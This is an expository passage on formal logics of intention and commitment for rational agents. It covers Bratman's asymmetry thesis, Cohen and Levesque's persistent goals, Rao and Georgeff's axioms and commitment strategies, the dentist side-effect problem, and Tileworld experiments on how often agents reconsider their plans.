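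Finally, intentions rule out incompatible options. Once the traveller intends to take the seven o'clock train, she can't also agree to a breakfast meeting at home that morning. Conflicting intentions are a fault, although it is ordinary to have conflicting desires. Bratman holds that, other things being equal, an agent should be able to do everything she intends in a world where her beliefs are true. He adds that some options are admissible even though they conflict with the agent's current beliefs. Suppose the traveller believes she will be at her desk on Friday, only because she usually is. If she decides to leave for Paris on Friday, she gives up this belief and the conflict disappears. But if she believes that no trains run on Friday, deciding to take one doesn't remove the conflict.

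Bratman concludes that intentions are a distinct kind of state, since no combination of beliefs and desires plays these roles. Adding more desires, such as a desire not to reopen the question, would not make the reduction work, because the agent would still weigh the new desire against the others, and it would be outweighed on a morning when staying at home looked attractive enough. To play the roles of an intention, that desire would itself have to be settled. This seems a good reply to a theory that builds an intention from the agent's beliefs and desires at one moment, but it is less clear that it works against a theory that also includes how long the agent's goals last.

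### The asymmetry thesis

If $\varphi$ states what the agent will do, the two halves of Bratman's asymmetry thesis are:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi) \land \mathrm{BEL}(\neg\varphi) \quad \text{is irrational}$$

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi) \land \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \quad \text{can be rational}$$

Suppose Leah intends to go swimming at six tomorrow morning. If she is convinced that she will sleep until eight, she can't sensibly plan around that intention, for example by arranging to meet a friend at the pool. If she is only unsure whether she will wake up in time, she can still intend to swim, and her doubt gives her a reason to set a second alarm.

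Both halves of the thesis count against the simple reduction. The first constraint does not apply to desires, since Leah can want to swim at six while being certain that she won't. And if intending to swim included believing that she will, she could not intend to swim without that belief, but this combination is common.

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, adopt a similar asymmetry for the preconditions of an action. In their example, a household robot called Bobby intends to cook dinner for some guests. It must not believe that the guests aren't coming, but it need not believe that they are. It can assume that they will come, and it should drop the intention if it finds out otherwise. Bobby does believe that its intended actions will have their effects, so if it intends to buy food, it can plan to cook the food. Van Zee and colleagues call this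 a weak belief because it depends on the robot's intentions, and they store it separately from beliefs that don't.

Their example also shows that requiring consistency does not always rule out enough options. Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later, but it has enough money for only one of them. The two intentions would be consistent if Bobby could rob a bank in between. If robbery were the only way to make them consistent, the logic might imply that Bobby will rob the bank, however much it wants to avoid doing so. Bobby should probably give up one of the purchases, even though it could make both by robbing the bank.

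### Intention as a persistent goal

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque aimed to capture the roles Bratman described, but they defined intention in terms of beliefs, goals, actions and time. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising because Bratman had argued strongly against reduction. It is perhaps less surprising if "goal" means what is true in every future the agent has selected, because selecting a future already goes further than wanting it.

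Meyer and colleagues give a slightly simplified version of the definition, which has three steps. Each world is a single timeline, so $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ will be true at some point in that world, and $\Box\neg p$ means that it never will be. The formula $A\ \mathrm{U}\ B$ means that $A$ stays true until $B$ is true.

$$\mathrm{AGOAL}(p) \equiv \mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond p) \land \mathrm{BEL}(\neg p)$$

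$$\mathrm{PGOAL}(p) \equiv \mathrm{AGOAL}(p) \land \big[\mathrm{AGOAL}(p)\ \mathrm{U}\ (\mathrm{BEL}(p) \lor \mathrm{BEL}(\Box\neg p))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(p) \equiv \mathrm{PGOAL}(p) \land \mathrm{BEL}(\Diamond\,\exists e\ \mathrm{HAPP}(e,p))$$

An achievement goal, AGOAL, is a goal that the agent believes it has not yet achieved. An achievement goal is a persistent goal, PGOAL, if the agent keeps it until the agent believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it never will. The agent intends $p$ if $p$ is a persistent goal and the agent believes that at some point it will do an action $e$ and $p$ will be true immediately afterwards. For example, the robot intends to have the parcel in the office if it keeps this goal until it believes that the parcel is there or never will be, and believes that its own action will get the parcel there.

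The original definition also allows the agent to drop a persistent goal when some further condition holds. Suppose a student has forgotten his key and plans to climb over the dormitory wall. If another student arrives and opens the door, the first student abandons the climb, although he has not climbed the wall and still could.

The requirement about the agent's own action is weak because $\mathrm{HAPP}(e,p)$ doesn't require $e$ to cause $p$. In the earlier example, a fire alarm will sound at one o'clock whatever the robot does. Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, the sounding of the alarm is one of the robot's goals and remains one until it happens. If the robot also expects to be rolling down a corridor at one o'clock, it believes that it will take some action after which the alarm sounds, so by the simplified definition it intends the alarm to sound.

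In another respect, the requirement is too strong. Sadek and Bretier, whose work Meyer and colleagues describe, point out that an agent may rely on someone else to finish the job. If the robot hands the parcel to a receptionist who is going upstairs, the robot's own action doesn't put the parcel in the office. They therefore require only that the agent do something after which $p$ eventually comes true. They also discuss a stronger definition, under which an agent is committed to every means it believes would work. Herzig and Longin object that this could commit someone to stealing a car if a train strike left no other way to reach Paris.

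Cohen and Levesque's original formulas put the agent's belief inside its goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give their definition of an intention to do an action $a$ as:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}_1(a) \equiv \mathrm{PGOAL}\big(\mathrm{DONE}(\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{HAPPENS}\ a)?\,;\,a)\big)$$

The question mark tests whether a condition holds, and the semicolon means "and then". So the agent is committed to having done $a$ immediately after believing that it was about to do $a$. This prevents the agent from fulfilling an intention without realising what it is doing. Intending a proposition is defined similarly, except that the agent must first believe that some action of its own is about to make the proposition true.

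Realism ensures the first half of the asymmetry thesis. If someone intends $p$, then $p$ comes true in all her goal worlds. Her goal worlds are all belief worlds, so she can't believe that $p$ will never come true. The second half causes more difficulty. The simplified definition requires her to believe that she will succeed. The original definition doesn't require this belief when she forms the intention, but she can't fulfil the intention unless she has the belief just before she acts. A darts player may intend to hit the bullseye while thinking that she will probably miss. If she hits it without believing, just before she throws, that she will, then by the original definition she has not done what she intended.

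### Singh's objections

In 1992 Munindar Singh raised three objections to Cohen and Levesque's theory. Creel and colleagues explain these objections and try to answer them. The first is that, under the theory, an agent's goals can come true without the agent doing anything. Suppose someone has the persistent goal of winning a lottery. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps such a goal forever, so she must eventually drop it. By definition, she can drop it only when she believes that she has won or that she never will. If she never comes to believe that winning is impossible, she must at some point believe that she has won. If she is also never wrong about having won, it follows that she wins, even though the derivation doesn't require her to buy a ticket.

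Singh's second objection concerns repeated actions. Suppose the robot knocks on an office door and immediately knocks again. Its intention to knock is a persistent goal of having just knocked, and having that persistent goal requires the robot to believe that it hasn't just knocked. After the first knock it has, so it can't intend the second.

Singh also objected that agents often have several intentions without knowing in advance how they will combine the steps. The robot might intend to deliver a parcel and collect a letter, and decide on the way when to stop for the letter. The definition requires it to believe, before starting, that the whole sequence of actions is about to happen, so it could complete both errands and still not have fulfilled its intentions by that standard.

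Creel and colleagues answer the first objection by assuming that agents don't put off acting forever. A persistent goal must then eventually lead to an intention with a plan, unless the agent comes to believe that the goal is impossible. For repeated actions, they require an intended action to have an expected outcome. A lumberjack intends each stroke to make a deeper cut than the last, so he can intend the same kind of stroke twice. But the requirement seems wrong for someone who repeats a dance step just because she enjoys it.

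To deal with combined errands, they distinguish a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong intention to act now. An agent with a strong intention is certain that its present action will bring about the outcome. This again excludes the darts player from having a strong intention to hit the bullseye, since she is about to throw but doesn't expect to hit it.

Singh also argued in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that a theory of commitment has to explain how commitment is rational for agents with limited resources, and that Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't do this satisfactorily. This was a serious objection because their theory was meant to formalize Bratman's, which explained the stability of intentions by people's lack of time.

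### The dentist example

The side-effect problem is how to stop a logic from implying that an agent intends every foreseen consequence of what it intends. In the standard example, from Cohen and Levesque, Ann intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. Bratman's account of what intentions do helps to explain why. She isn't looking for ways to make the filling hurt, she has no reason to refuse an anaesthetic, and she won't go back to try again if the filling turns out to be painless.

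Cohen and Levesque (1990) say in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* that their theory shows how agents can foresee side effects without intending all of them. In every world Ann believes possible, a filling comes with pain. Her goal worlds are all among these worlds and all contain the filling, so they all contain pain. She isn't in pain yet, so the pain is an achievement goal, but it may not be a persistent one. Suppose that on Wednesday Ann reads about anaesthetics and comes to believe that the filling could be painless. Her goal worlds now include some without pain, so she has dropped the goal without believing that she has achieved it or that it is impossible. The pain was therefore never a persistent goal, and she never intended it.

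Rao and Georgeff, drawing on a 1990 commentary by James Allen, object that this solution relies on goals changing over time and not on any intrinsic difference between intending and believing. If Ann always believes that the filling will hurt, the pain remains a goal until she feels it, which makes it a persistent goal. Since she also believes that her own action of sitting down in the dentist's chair will lead to the pain, she intends it.

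This objection seems decisive. Whether Ann intends the pain on Monday should not depend on what she reads on Wednesday. Two patients could have the same beliefs and goals on Monday, yet by this definition only the one who never hears about anaesthetics would intend the pain.

According to Meyer and colleagues, Su and colleagues removed the side-effect problem from this kind of theory by replacing sets of accessible worlds with structures called neighbourhoods in the semantics of preference. The drawback is that an agent can then prefer a conjunction without preferring each part of it. For example, Ann could prefer that the dentist fill her tooth and polish it, without preferring that he fill it.

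### Intention as a basic operator

Rao and Georgeff responded by leaving intention undefined and using axioms to connect it to belief, goals and action. Separate rules for revising intentions, rather than the concept of intention itself, now determine how long an intention lasts. What Ann intends on Monday therefore depends only on her intention worlds on Monday.

Axioms AI2 to AI6 are:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
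|---|---|---|
| AI2 | $\mathrm{INTEND}(\alpha) \supset \mathrm{GOAL}(\alpha)$ | If the agent intends an O-formula, it has that formula as a goal. |
| AI3 | $\mathrm{INTEND}(\text{does}(e)) \supset \text{does}(e)$ | If the agent intends to do a simple action next, it attempts that action. |
| AI4 | $\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi) \supset \mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi))$ | If the agent intends something, it believes that it intends it. |
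| AI5 | $\mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi) \supset \mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi))$ | If the agent has a goal, it believes that it has it. |
| AI6 | $\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi) \supset \mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi))$ | If the agent intends something, it has the goal of intending it. |

AI3 represents the idea that intentions control conduct. It applies only to single simple actions, and it requires only that the agent attempt them, since the environment may determine whether the agent succeeds. The converse doesn't hold, so the agent can do things it doesn't intend. Meyer and colleagues find AI3 rather strict, because an agent might reasonably postpone an intended action. Rao and Georgeff could reply that an agent who postpones the action no longer intends to do it *next*. But the agent would then have to give up one intention and form another whenever it waits.

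By AI6, someone who intends to smoke after lunch also has the goal of intending to smoke, even if she wishes she didn't intend it. This is less strange than it sounds because, as with the fire alarm, anything true in every goal world counts as a goal in this logic, whether or not the agent is trying to bring it about. A sub-world keeps all the present facts of the world it comes from, including facts about what the agent intends. By AI4, Ann has her intention in every belief world, so she also has it in every goal world that comes from a belief world. AI6 adds only that she has it in any other goal worlds too.

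These axioms allow the robot to intend something without believing that it will succeed, since it need only believe that success is one of its options. The other half of the asymmetry thesis holds only in a weak form. The logic rules out intending something while believing it impossible, but Bratman's claim also covers Leah's belief that she could get up at six but won't. No formula in this logic expresses that belief, because a time tree shows her options but not which one she will take.

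Making intention basic also removes Singh's second and third objections. The robot can intend to knock when it has just knocked, and it can have two intentions before it knows how to combine them. The first objection is harder to answer. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their first theorems about committed agents derive eventual success without AI3, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent acts intentionally. They then prove another theorem about agents who perform only intended actions and keep their relevant beliefs while doing so.

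### The painless filling

In Rao and Georgeff's treatment of the dentist example, Ann can have a belief world $b_1$ with two branches. On one she goes to the dentist, gets a filling and feels pain, and on the other she stays at home and has neither. Removing the second branch gives the goal world $g_1$, and since she intends to go, her intention world $i_1$ can be the same tree. If $g_1$ and $i_1$ were her only goal and intention worlds, pain would be inevitable in both, so she would intend it.

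So Rao and Georgeff add a goal world, $g_2$, the same solution as for the fire alarm. In $g_2$ and its intention world, $i_2$, Ann gets the filling and feels no pain. She still intends the filling, because it happens in both intention worlds, but she doesn't intend the pain, because it doesn't happen in $i_2$.

The logic does imply that someone who intends the filling, and also intends that *if* she has the filling she feels pain, intends the pain:

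$$\mathrm{INTEND}(f) \land \mathrm{INTEND}(f \supset p) \supset \mathrm{INTEND}(p)$$

Ann believes the conditional $f \supset p$ but doesn't intend it, because it is false in $i_2$. This solution depends on the extra world, because every branch of $b_1$ with a filling also has pain. Rao and Georgeff's general proofs also rely on goal worlds that the agent doesn't consider possible.

It is unclear what the painless world, $i_2$, represents. By their own description, intention worlds are ones the agent has committed to attempting to realise. Ann has made no such commitment about $i_2$, since she is certain that a painless filling won't happen.

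Thinking of $g_2$ as what Ann would have liked works only for unwelcome side effects, such as the pain. Suppose Ann foresees that her appointment will keep the dentist's assistant busy, and she doesn't care either way. To stop the logic from implying that she intends this, we need a world in which she has the filling and the assistant is idle, but she has no wish for such a world. She might even be glad that the assistant has work, without having made the appointment for that purpose.

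A better reading is that goal and intention worlds include any future that would fulfil the agent's aim, even one she believes is unlikely or impossible. Ann's aim is to have her tooth filled, and a painless filling would fulfil it, as would one that left the assistant idle. So $g_1$ and $g_2$ both belong in the set, for a reason that doesn't depend on what Ann wishes for.

But to apply this reading, we must already know that Ann's aim is the filling and not the pain. A cruel dentist might drill into a tooth because he wants to hurt the patient. We could give him an intention world in which he drills and the patient feels nothing. His model would still satisfy all the axioms, but it would imply that he doesn't intend the pain. We could also leave $g_2$ and $i_2$ out of Ann's model, which would still satisfy the axioms but imply that she intends to suffer. The axioms don't determine which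 model is right in either case.

Rao and Georgeff have therefore shown that foreseeing a side effect doesn't *force* an agent to intend it, however firmly and permanently she believes it will happen. This is an advantage over the persistent-goal definition. Their claim to avoid all variations of the problem is correct only in this sense. Their logic can represent the difference between Ann and the cruel dentist but doesn't explain it. Bratman's roles plausibly do, since the dentist would drill again if the patient felt nothing, while Ann would go home.

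### Contents that are true in the same worlds

This disagreement was still unresolved in 2017, when Herzig, Lorini and colleagues judged in *BDI logics for BDI architectures* that there was no agreed logical account of intentions. They complained that logicians and builders of BDI systems had worked separately and had not helped each other. Few formal theories addressed how agents revise intentions or how desires can contradict one another. They also found little work connecting intention to action, planning and belief revision, and recommended closer ties with researchers in those fields. Van Zee and colleagues later took up part of this programme with rules for revising beliefs and intentions together, in which each intention is an action paired with a time.

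In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argued that the side-effect problem is worse than the original dentist example suggests, because someone can intend one thing without intending another even when the two are true in exactly the same worlds. A logic that allows this is called *hyperintensional*.

In their own dental example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50 per cent. He intends to have a 50 per cent chance of keeping his teeth but doesn't intend to have a 50 per cent chance of losing them, though he knows the two are equivalent. Rao and Georgeff's method of adding a world, such as one with a painless filling, can't account for this difference, because no world has one of these chances without the other.

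Some side effects are unintended because the agent doesn't know about them. Khaitovich and Özgün describe someone who intends to keep to a vegan diet but doesn't intend to avoid cysteine, because she doesn't know what it is. Logics that restrict intentions to what the agent has thought about can handle this case, but not Ann's, because she has thought about the pain.

Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein proposed in 2023 that intentions answer a decision problem, a question about what to do. They represented the problem by dividing all possible worlds into groups, one for each complete solution. An agent can then intend only propositions that the groups are fine enough to distinguish. Khaitovich and Özgün object with the case of a railway clerk who has 48 tickets, one for each hourly departure over a day from each of two platforms. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13), which the clerk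 knows leaves platform 2 at 13:00. Each ticket number corresponds to one platform and one time, so any division fine enough to distinguish the tickets also distinguishes the platforms and times. The 2023 account therefore implies that the clerk also intends the customer to have a ticket for a train leaving platform 2, and for one leaving at 13:00, even though she is thinking only about the number on the ticket.

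Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat decision problems as basic items with no worlds inside them. In their logic, $I\alpha$ means that the agent intends $\alpha$:

$$I\alpha \text{ is true at } w \iff R(w) \subseteq [\alpha] \ \text{ and } \ f(w) \in s(\alpha)$$

Here $R(w)$ is the set of worlds in which the agent's intentions are fulfilled, and $[\alpha]$ is the set of worlds in which $\alpha$ is true. $f(w)$ is the agent's decision problem, and $s(\alpha)$ is the set of problems that bringing about $\alpha$ would at least partly solve. So $\alpha$ must be true whenever the agent's intentions are fulfilled, and bringing it about must at least partly solve the agent's problem.

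A model with a single world is enough to show that an agent can intend a proposition $p$ without intending an equivalent proposition $q$. Both are true in that world. The model has two unrelated problems, $a$ and $b$, and a third, $c$, which combines them. Bringing about $p$ helps to solve $a$ and $c$, and bringing about $q$ helps to solve $b$ and $c$. An agent dealing with problem $a$ intends $p$ and doesn't intend $q$. In the teeth example, $a$ might be how to save the teeth.

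The logic keeps several principles that intentions plausibly obey. An agent who intends $\varphi$ doesn't intend its negation, and an agent who intends two things intends both together. If the agent intends $\varphi$ and $\varphi$ necessarily implies $\psi$, the agent intends $\psi$ only if $\psi$ is a solution to its problem. This also handles the case of the robot whose goal of delivering the parcel implied the goal that the parcel either reaches the office or falls down the stairs. The robot doesn't intend this disjunction unless parcels falling downstairs are part of its decision problem.

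This account also doesn't need a painless world to explain why Ann doesn't intend the pain. Every world in $R(w)$ can contain pain, as she believes it must, and she still doesn't intend it if it isn't part of the solution to her problem. But the modeller now has to decide which propositions solve which problems, just as Rao and Georgeff's modeller had to decide which worlds to include. Khaitovich and Özgün justify their choices by saying that an agent intends only what she believes is under her control, and they leave a formal account of control to future work. This condition may not give the right result for Ann, because she can avoid the pain by staying at home, so in one ordinary sense she controls whether she has it.

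A further difficulty arises when the agent considered the side effect in making her decision. In this logic, $s(\varphi)$ and $s(\neg\varphi)$ are always the same set, because both concern the question of whether $\varphi$. Suppose the dentist offers Ann an anaesthetic, and whether to avoid the pain is part of what she has to decide. She declines because she needs to drive home afterwards. Avoiding pain would have partly solved her problem, so in this logic being in pain is also a partial solution. Pain is true in every world where her intentions are fulfilled, so the logic implies that she intends it. Yet Ann has merely accepted the pain in order to be able to drive. A defender could reply that her real decision was about the anaesthetic and not the pain, but then we need a way to tell which of the things she considered were part of her decision problem.

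## Commitment

"Committed" can mean different things when applied to an agent. Suppose a delivery robot is climbing the stairs, intending to have a parcel in the office by noon. Calling it committed may mean that this intention keeps it climbing, without stopping on every landing to consider doing something else. It may also mean that the robot follows a rule about when to give the intention up, or that it has promised the parcel to somebody.

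A promise is a relation between two agents. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, call it a social commitment, and contrast it with the psychological commitment that an agent has to its own intentions. Suppose the robot has told Maya, who works in the office, that it will bring the parcel by noon. If it then drops its intention, it still owes her the parcel unless she releases it from the promise. If she releases it but the message gets lost, the robot will go on intending to make a delivery that it no longer owes her.

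Singh recalls in *Commitments for MAS* that he came to separate psychological from social commitment while thinking about how an organisation could commit to a course of action. He adds that AI researchers were used to the psychological kind and resisted the social kind, though Cristiano Castelfranchi supported it. Castelfranchi also introduced the idea that a social commitment has a witness, who certifies that one agent has made the commitment to another.

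*Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) counts obligations as part of an agent's mental state, along with its beliefs, decisions and capabilities. Shoham's programming language AGENT0 uses commitments in this way. This is convenient because programmers have to store promises somewhere. But a stored obligation is only a record of the promise, so the robot would still owe Maya the parcel if it lost the record.

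How strongly an agent is committed to an intention is easy to confuse with its rule for dropping that intention, because both concern a single agent. Suppose two robots each give up a delivery only when they learn that it is impossible. One checks the route at every step, and the other only at the top of each flight of stairs. Both follow the same rule, but the robot that checks less often is more strongly committed to its intention.

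According to Singh, Rao and Georgeff, researchers now generally agree that commitment is part of how an agent revises its intentions. Cohen and Levesque had made it part of the definition of intention. Separating the two lets a designer change how an agent revises its intentions without changing what "intend" means.

### Three commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff call such a rule a commitment strategy and define three of them. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up the intention if it stops believing success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention until it either believes it has succeeded or no longer has success as a goal.

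Let $J$ stand for $\mathrm{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)$, the intention that $\varphi$ will come true whatever happens. The axioms are:

$$\text{AI9a (blind):}\quad J \supset \text{inevitable}\,\big[\,J\ \mathrm{U}\ \mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)\,\big]$$

$$\text{AI9b (single-minded):}\quad J \supset \text{inevitable}\,\big[\,J\ \mathrm{U}\ (\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\,\big]$$

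$$\text{AI9c (open-minded):}\quad J \supset \text{inevitable}\,\big[\,J\ \mathrm{U}\ (\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\,\big]$$

The "until" in these axioms is weak. $A\ \mathrm{U}\ B$ is true if $A$ holds until $B$ does, but also if $A$ holds forever and $B$ never does. So AI9a on its own allows an agent to keep an intention for all eternity without success. A further axiom, AI8, rules this out:

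$$\text{AI8:}\quad \mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi) \supset \text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\,\neg\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi)$$

The axiom of no infinite deferral (AI8) requires an agent to give up every intention eventually, whatever happens. Rao and Georgeff want it to exclude procrastination, but it also applies to intentions with no natural end. A rover that intends to keep its battery charged would eventually have to drop that intention, even if the rover and its battery lasted forever. Rao and Georgeff suggest that AI8 could apply only to intentions to act.

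### Why a blindly committed agent believes it has succeeded

From AI8 and AI9a, Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has done what it intended:

1. Suppose the agent has the intention $J$.
2. By AI9a, every path is of one of two kinds. Either the agent keeps $J$ until it believes $\varphi$, or it keeps $J$ forever.
3. By AI8, every path includes a time when the agent doesn't have $J$, so it never keeps $J$ forever.
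4. On every path, therefore, the agent eventually believes $\varphi$. In symbols, $\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\,\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)$.

AI8 requires the agent to give up the intention, and AI9a allows this only once the agent believes that it has succeeded, so the agent must come to believe that it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff themselves object that the proof never uses AI3, which links intention to action. The theorem would therefore also hold for a robot that never acted on its intention.

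Sitting in the lobby doesn't cause a robot to believe that it has delivered a parcel. A robot that can see the parcel in its tray and never comes to believe that it has delivered the parcel must violate either AI8 or AI9a, so the theorem doesn't apply to that robot.

The corresponding theorems for the other strategies need an extra condition. A single-minded agent must keep believing that success is possible until it believes that it has succeeded, and an open-minded agent must keep success as a goal until then. Rao and Georgeff object that an agent can't ensure that these conditions hold. An agent may also believe that it has succeeded when it hasn't, so they add the axiom $\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \supset \varphi$, which makes the agent "competent". They concede that real agents would find it hard to have only true beliefs about the future.

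They then try to reintroduce action with a theorem about a single-minded agent that intends some simple action at every moment and doesn't lose its beliefs as it acts. If it believes that it can still achieve $\varphi$ after the next action, it still believes this once it has acted. Such an agent never stops believing that success is possible, so the earlier theorem applies.

This seems only a small improvement. Suppose the delivery has no deadline and the robot drives in circles round the lobby. It intends each circle, and after each one it believes, correctly, that it could still deliver the parcel. It meets the new conditions, so the theorem implies that it will eventually believe it has delivered the parcel. The guarantee still comes from AI8, because nothing requires the robot's actions to bring the delivery any closer.

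*Formal Methods in DAI* treats the point differently, although Rao and Georgeff co-wrote it. In its logic, an agent can persist with an intention and never succeed. To succeed, it must act on the intention and know how to achieve what it intends. Someone who can dial every combination on a safe is able, in a sense, to open it, but doesn't know how to unless they know which combination to dial. Singh's complaint that goals come true too easily in Cohen and Levesque's theory therefore also applies to the 1991 theorems about competent agents.

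An agent can abandon a plan because it expects the plan to succeed. In a story that Drew McDermott used in 1982, Little Nell is tied to a railway track and Dudley plans to rescue her. He reasons that he will carry out his plan, so Nell will be safe. He then concludes that she doesn't need rescuing and drops the plan.

Rao and Georgeff reply that their agent believes the theorem about intentional action, so it expects to succeed *if* it keeps acting as it intends and recognizes that it may fail otherwise. Their axioms also help, because they let the agent drop its intention when it believes $\varphi$, but not when it believes only that $\varphi$ will come true, so Dudley has to keep his plan until he believes that Nell is already safe.

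### A closed route and a recalled parcel

The strategies give different results when something goes wrong. Let $p$ again be the proposition that the parcel is in the office by noon, and suppose the robot intends $\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p$. At 11:40 one of two things happens. In the first, the robot finds the stairs closed and the lift broken, so it has no way up. In the second, the stairs are clear, but the sender asks for the parcel back.

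The earlier axioms AI1 and AI2 connect the robot's intention to its goals and beliefs. Anything that is true on every path is true on at least one, so the robot also intends $\text{optional}\,\Diamond p$. This is an O-formula, which means that both axioms apply to it:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{INTEND}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p) \;\overset{\text{AI2}}{\Rightarrow}\; \mathrm{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p) \;\overset{\text{AI1}}{\Rightarrow}\; \mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p)$$

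When the route closes, the robot stops believing that it can deliver the parcel, so $\mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p)$ becomes false. By AI1, $\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p)$ is then false too, and AI9c allows an open-minded agent to drop its intention under this condition. AI9c doesn't require the agent to drop it, because an "until" formula doesn't constrain what happens afterwards. That requirement comes from AI2, since the robot can't intend something that isn't among its goals.

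When the sender recalls the parcel, the robot still believes that it could deliver it. If the robot adopts the goal of returning the parcel to her, its goal worlds contain only branches on which the parcel goes back, so $\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p)$ is false. Again, AI9c permits the open-minded robot to drop the intention, and AI2 requires it to. AI1 isn't needed here because the robot loses the goal without changing its beliefs about what is possible.

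| Strategy | No way up | Parcel recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | may not drop the intention | may not drop the intention |
| Single-minded | drops it | may not drop the intention |
| Open-minded | drops it | drops it |

Where the table doesn't allow the robot to drop its intention, AI1 and AI2 have the odd consequence that it must also keep certain beliefs and goals. A blindly committed robot has to keep its intention until it believes that it has succeeded, and as long as it has the intention, it has to believe that success is possible. It therefore can't believe that there is no way up while it is still trying to deliver the parcel, even if there really is no way up. For the same reason, a single-minded robot can't give up the *goal* of delivering the parcel while it thinks delivery is possible. It has to keep the goal because it has the intention, whereas one would expect an intention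 to depend on the goal it serves.

Under AI9b, a single-minded agent can also drop an intention when it doesn't believe that success is possible, which is a weaker condition than believing that success is impossible. Suppose a notice makes the robot unsure whether there is any way up. Only some of its belief worlds then contain a route, so it no longer believes that it can deliver the parcel. By AI1 and AI2 it has to give up the delivery at once, without going to look. If the delivery were a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense, the robot would keep it, because an agent drops such a goal only when it believes that it will never succeed.

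The axiom for open-mindedness is also incomplete because it doesn't specify when an agent should change its goals. An open-minded robot that ignored the sender's message would keep its goal and carry on upstairs, just as a single-minded one would. Rao and Georgeff say they deal only with how agents maintain intentions, not with how agents form them or modify them when circumstances change.

They also describe a mixed strategy, in which the agent is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. If somebody repairs the lift while the robot is on the stairs, the robot keeps climbing, but it can still give up the delivery. However, if the sender recalls the parcel, a robot that treats climbing the stairs as a separate intention and is single-minded about it will finish the climb even though it no longer has any reason to be upstairs. To prevent this, a designer would need to make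 the robot's commitment to the means depend on its commitment to the end.

Agent programs can handle this by recording which plan serves which goal. In the program loop that Singh, Rao and Georgeff describe, the agent chooses among its options, acts, takes in new events, and drops the goals and intentions it has achieved or can't achieve. In their example, John is thirsty and decides to have a soda. He opens the refrigerator, finds no soda and drops that intention. He still has the goal of quenching his thirst, so he drinks water from the tap.

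### Bold and cautious agents

A commitment strategy doesn't determine how often an agent should check whether it has a reason to drop its intention. Checking takes time, and the world keeps changing meanwhile. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity.

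They used a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by bringing tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. As the agent works, objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. An agent that never reconsiders may carry a tile towards a hole that has vanished, but one that keeps reconsidering may lose so much time that the hole vanishes before the agent reaches it.

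Kinny and Georgeff's experiments showed that committing to plans can benefit an agent. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the test in a more complicated Tileworld. In the original version, every goal was to fill a hole, and how the agent filled it didn't affect the score, so the agent had little to think about. Pollack's agents also had to refuel and stockpile tiles. They scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, and could carry several tiles at once, though this burned fuel faster.

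Her agents filtered their options by ignoring new ones that conflicted with their existing plans, unless an option looked important enough to override the filter. She varied the strength of the filter over 14 levels. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered anything before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed. She also varied the average rate of change over 11 levels, and ran 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. She measured success by the agent's normalised score, which she called effectiveness.

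More committed agents tended to do better. The most committed agent scored statistically significantly higher than the least committed at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest, nine of the eleven tested. In the slowest world, an agent could sometimes complete every task, and scores varied too much to show a clear difference. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly every task.

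The filter's advantage first grew as the world sped up, then peaked and shrank. Pollack explains this by two effects that both strengthen with the rate of change. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. In a faster world, time spent thinking does more harm, so the filter helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each opportunity it ignores matters more. Within the range she tested, the harm from ignoring opportunities never outweighed the benefit of thinking less.

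The result doesn't favour blind commitment in Rao and Georgeff's sense, because Pollack varied how readily an agent reconsidered, not what would justify it in dropping a plan. An agent's filter could also still let an important option through. The gain from more commitment and the harm from less both levelled off after a certain point. The Tileworld is deliberately artificial, so results from it can't determine how often a delivery robot should check its messages, but they do give a reason not to check on every step. Checking too rarely also causes problems. An open-minded robot that checks only on arrival will climb four floors before it finds out that the sender wants her parcel back.

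### A database of planned actions

Another weakness of AI8 is that it only prevents an agent from putting something off forever. Van Zee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot, Bobby. The first version of Bobby drops each task as soon as somebody gives it another, so it never finishes anything. After an update, Bobby keeps its commitments but leaves them until the last moment. Its owner wants dinner at seven and the shop closes at five, so Bobby sets out just before five, has to wait at an open bridge, and arrives after closing time. Dinner is ruined even though Bobby didn't put off the shopping forever.

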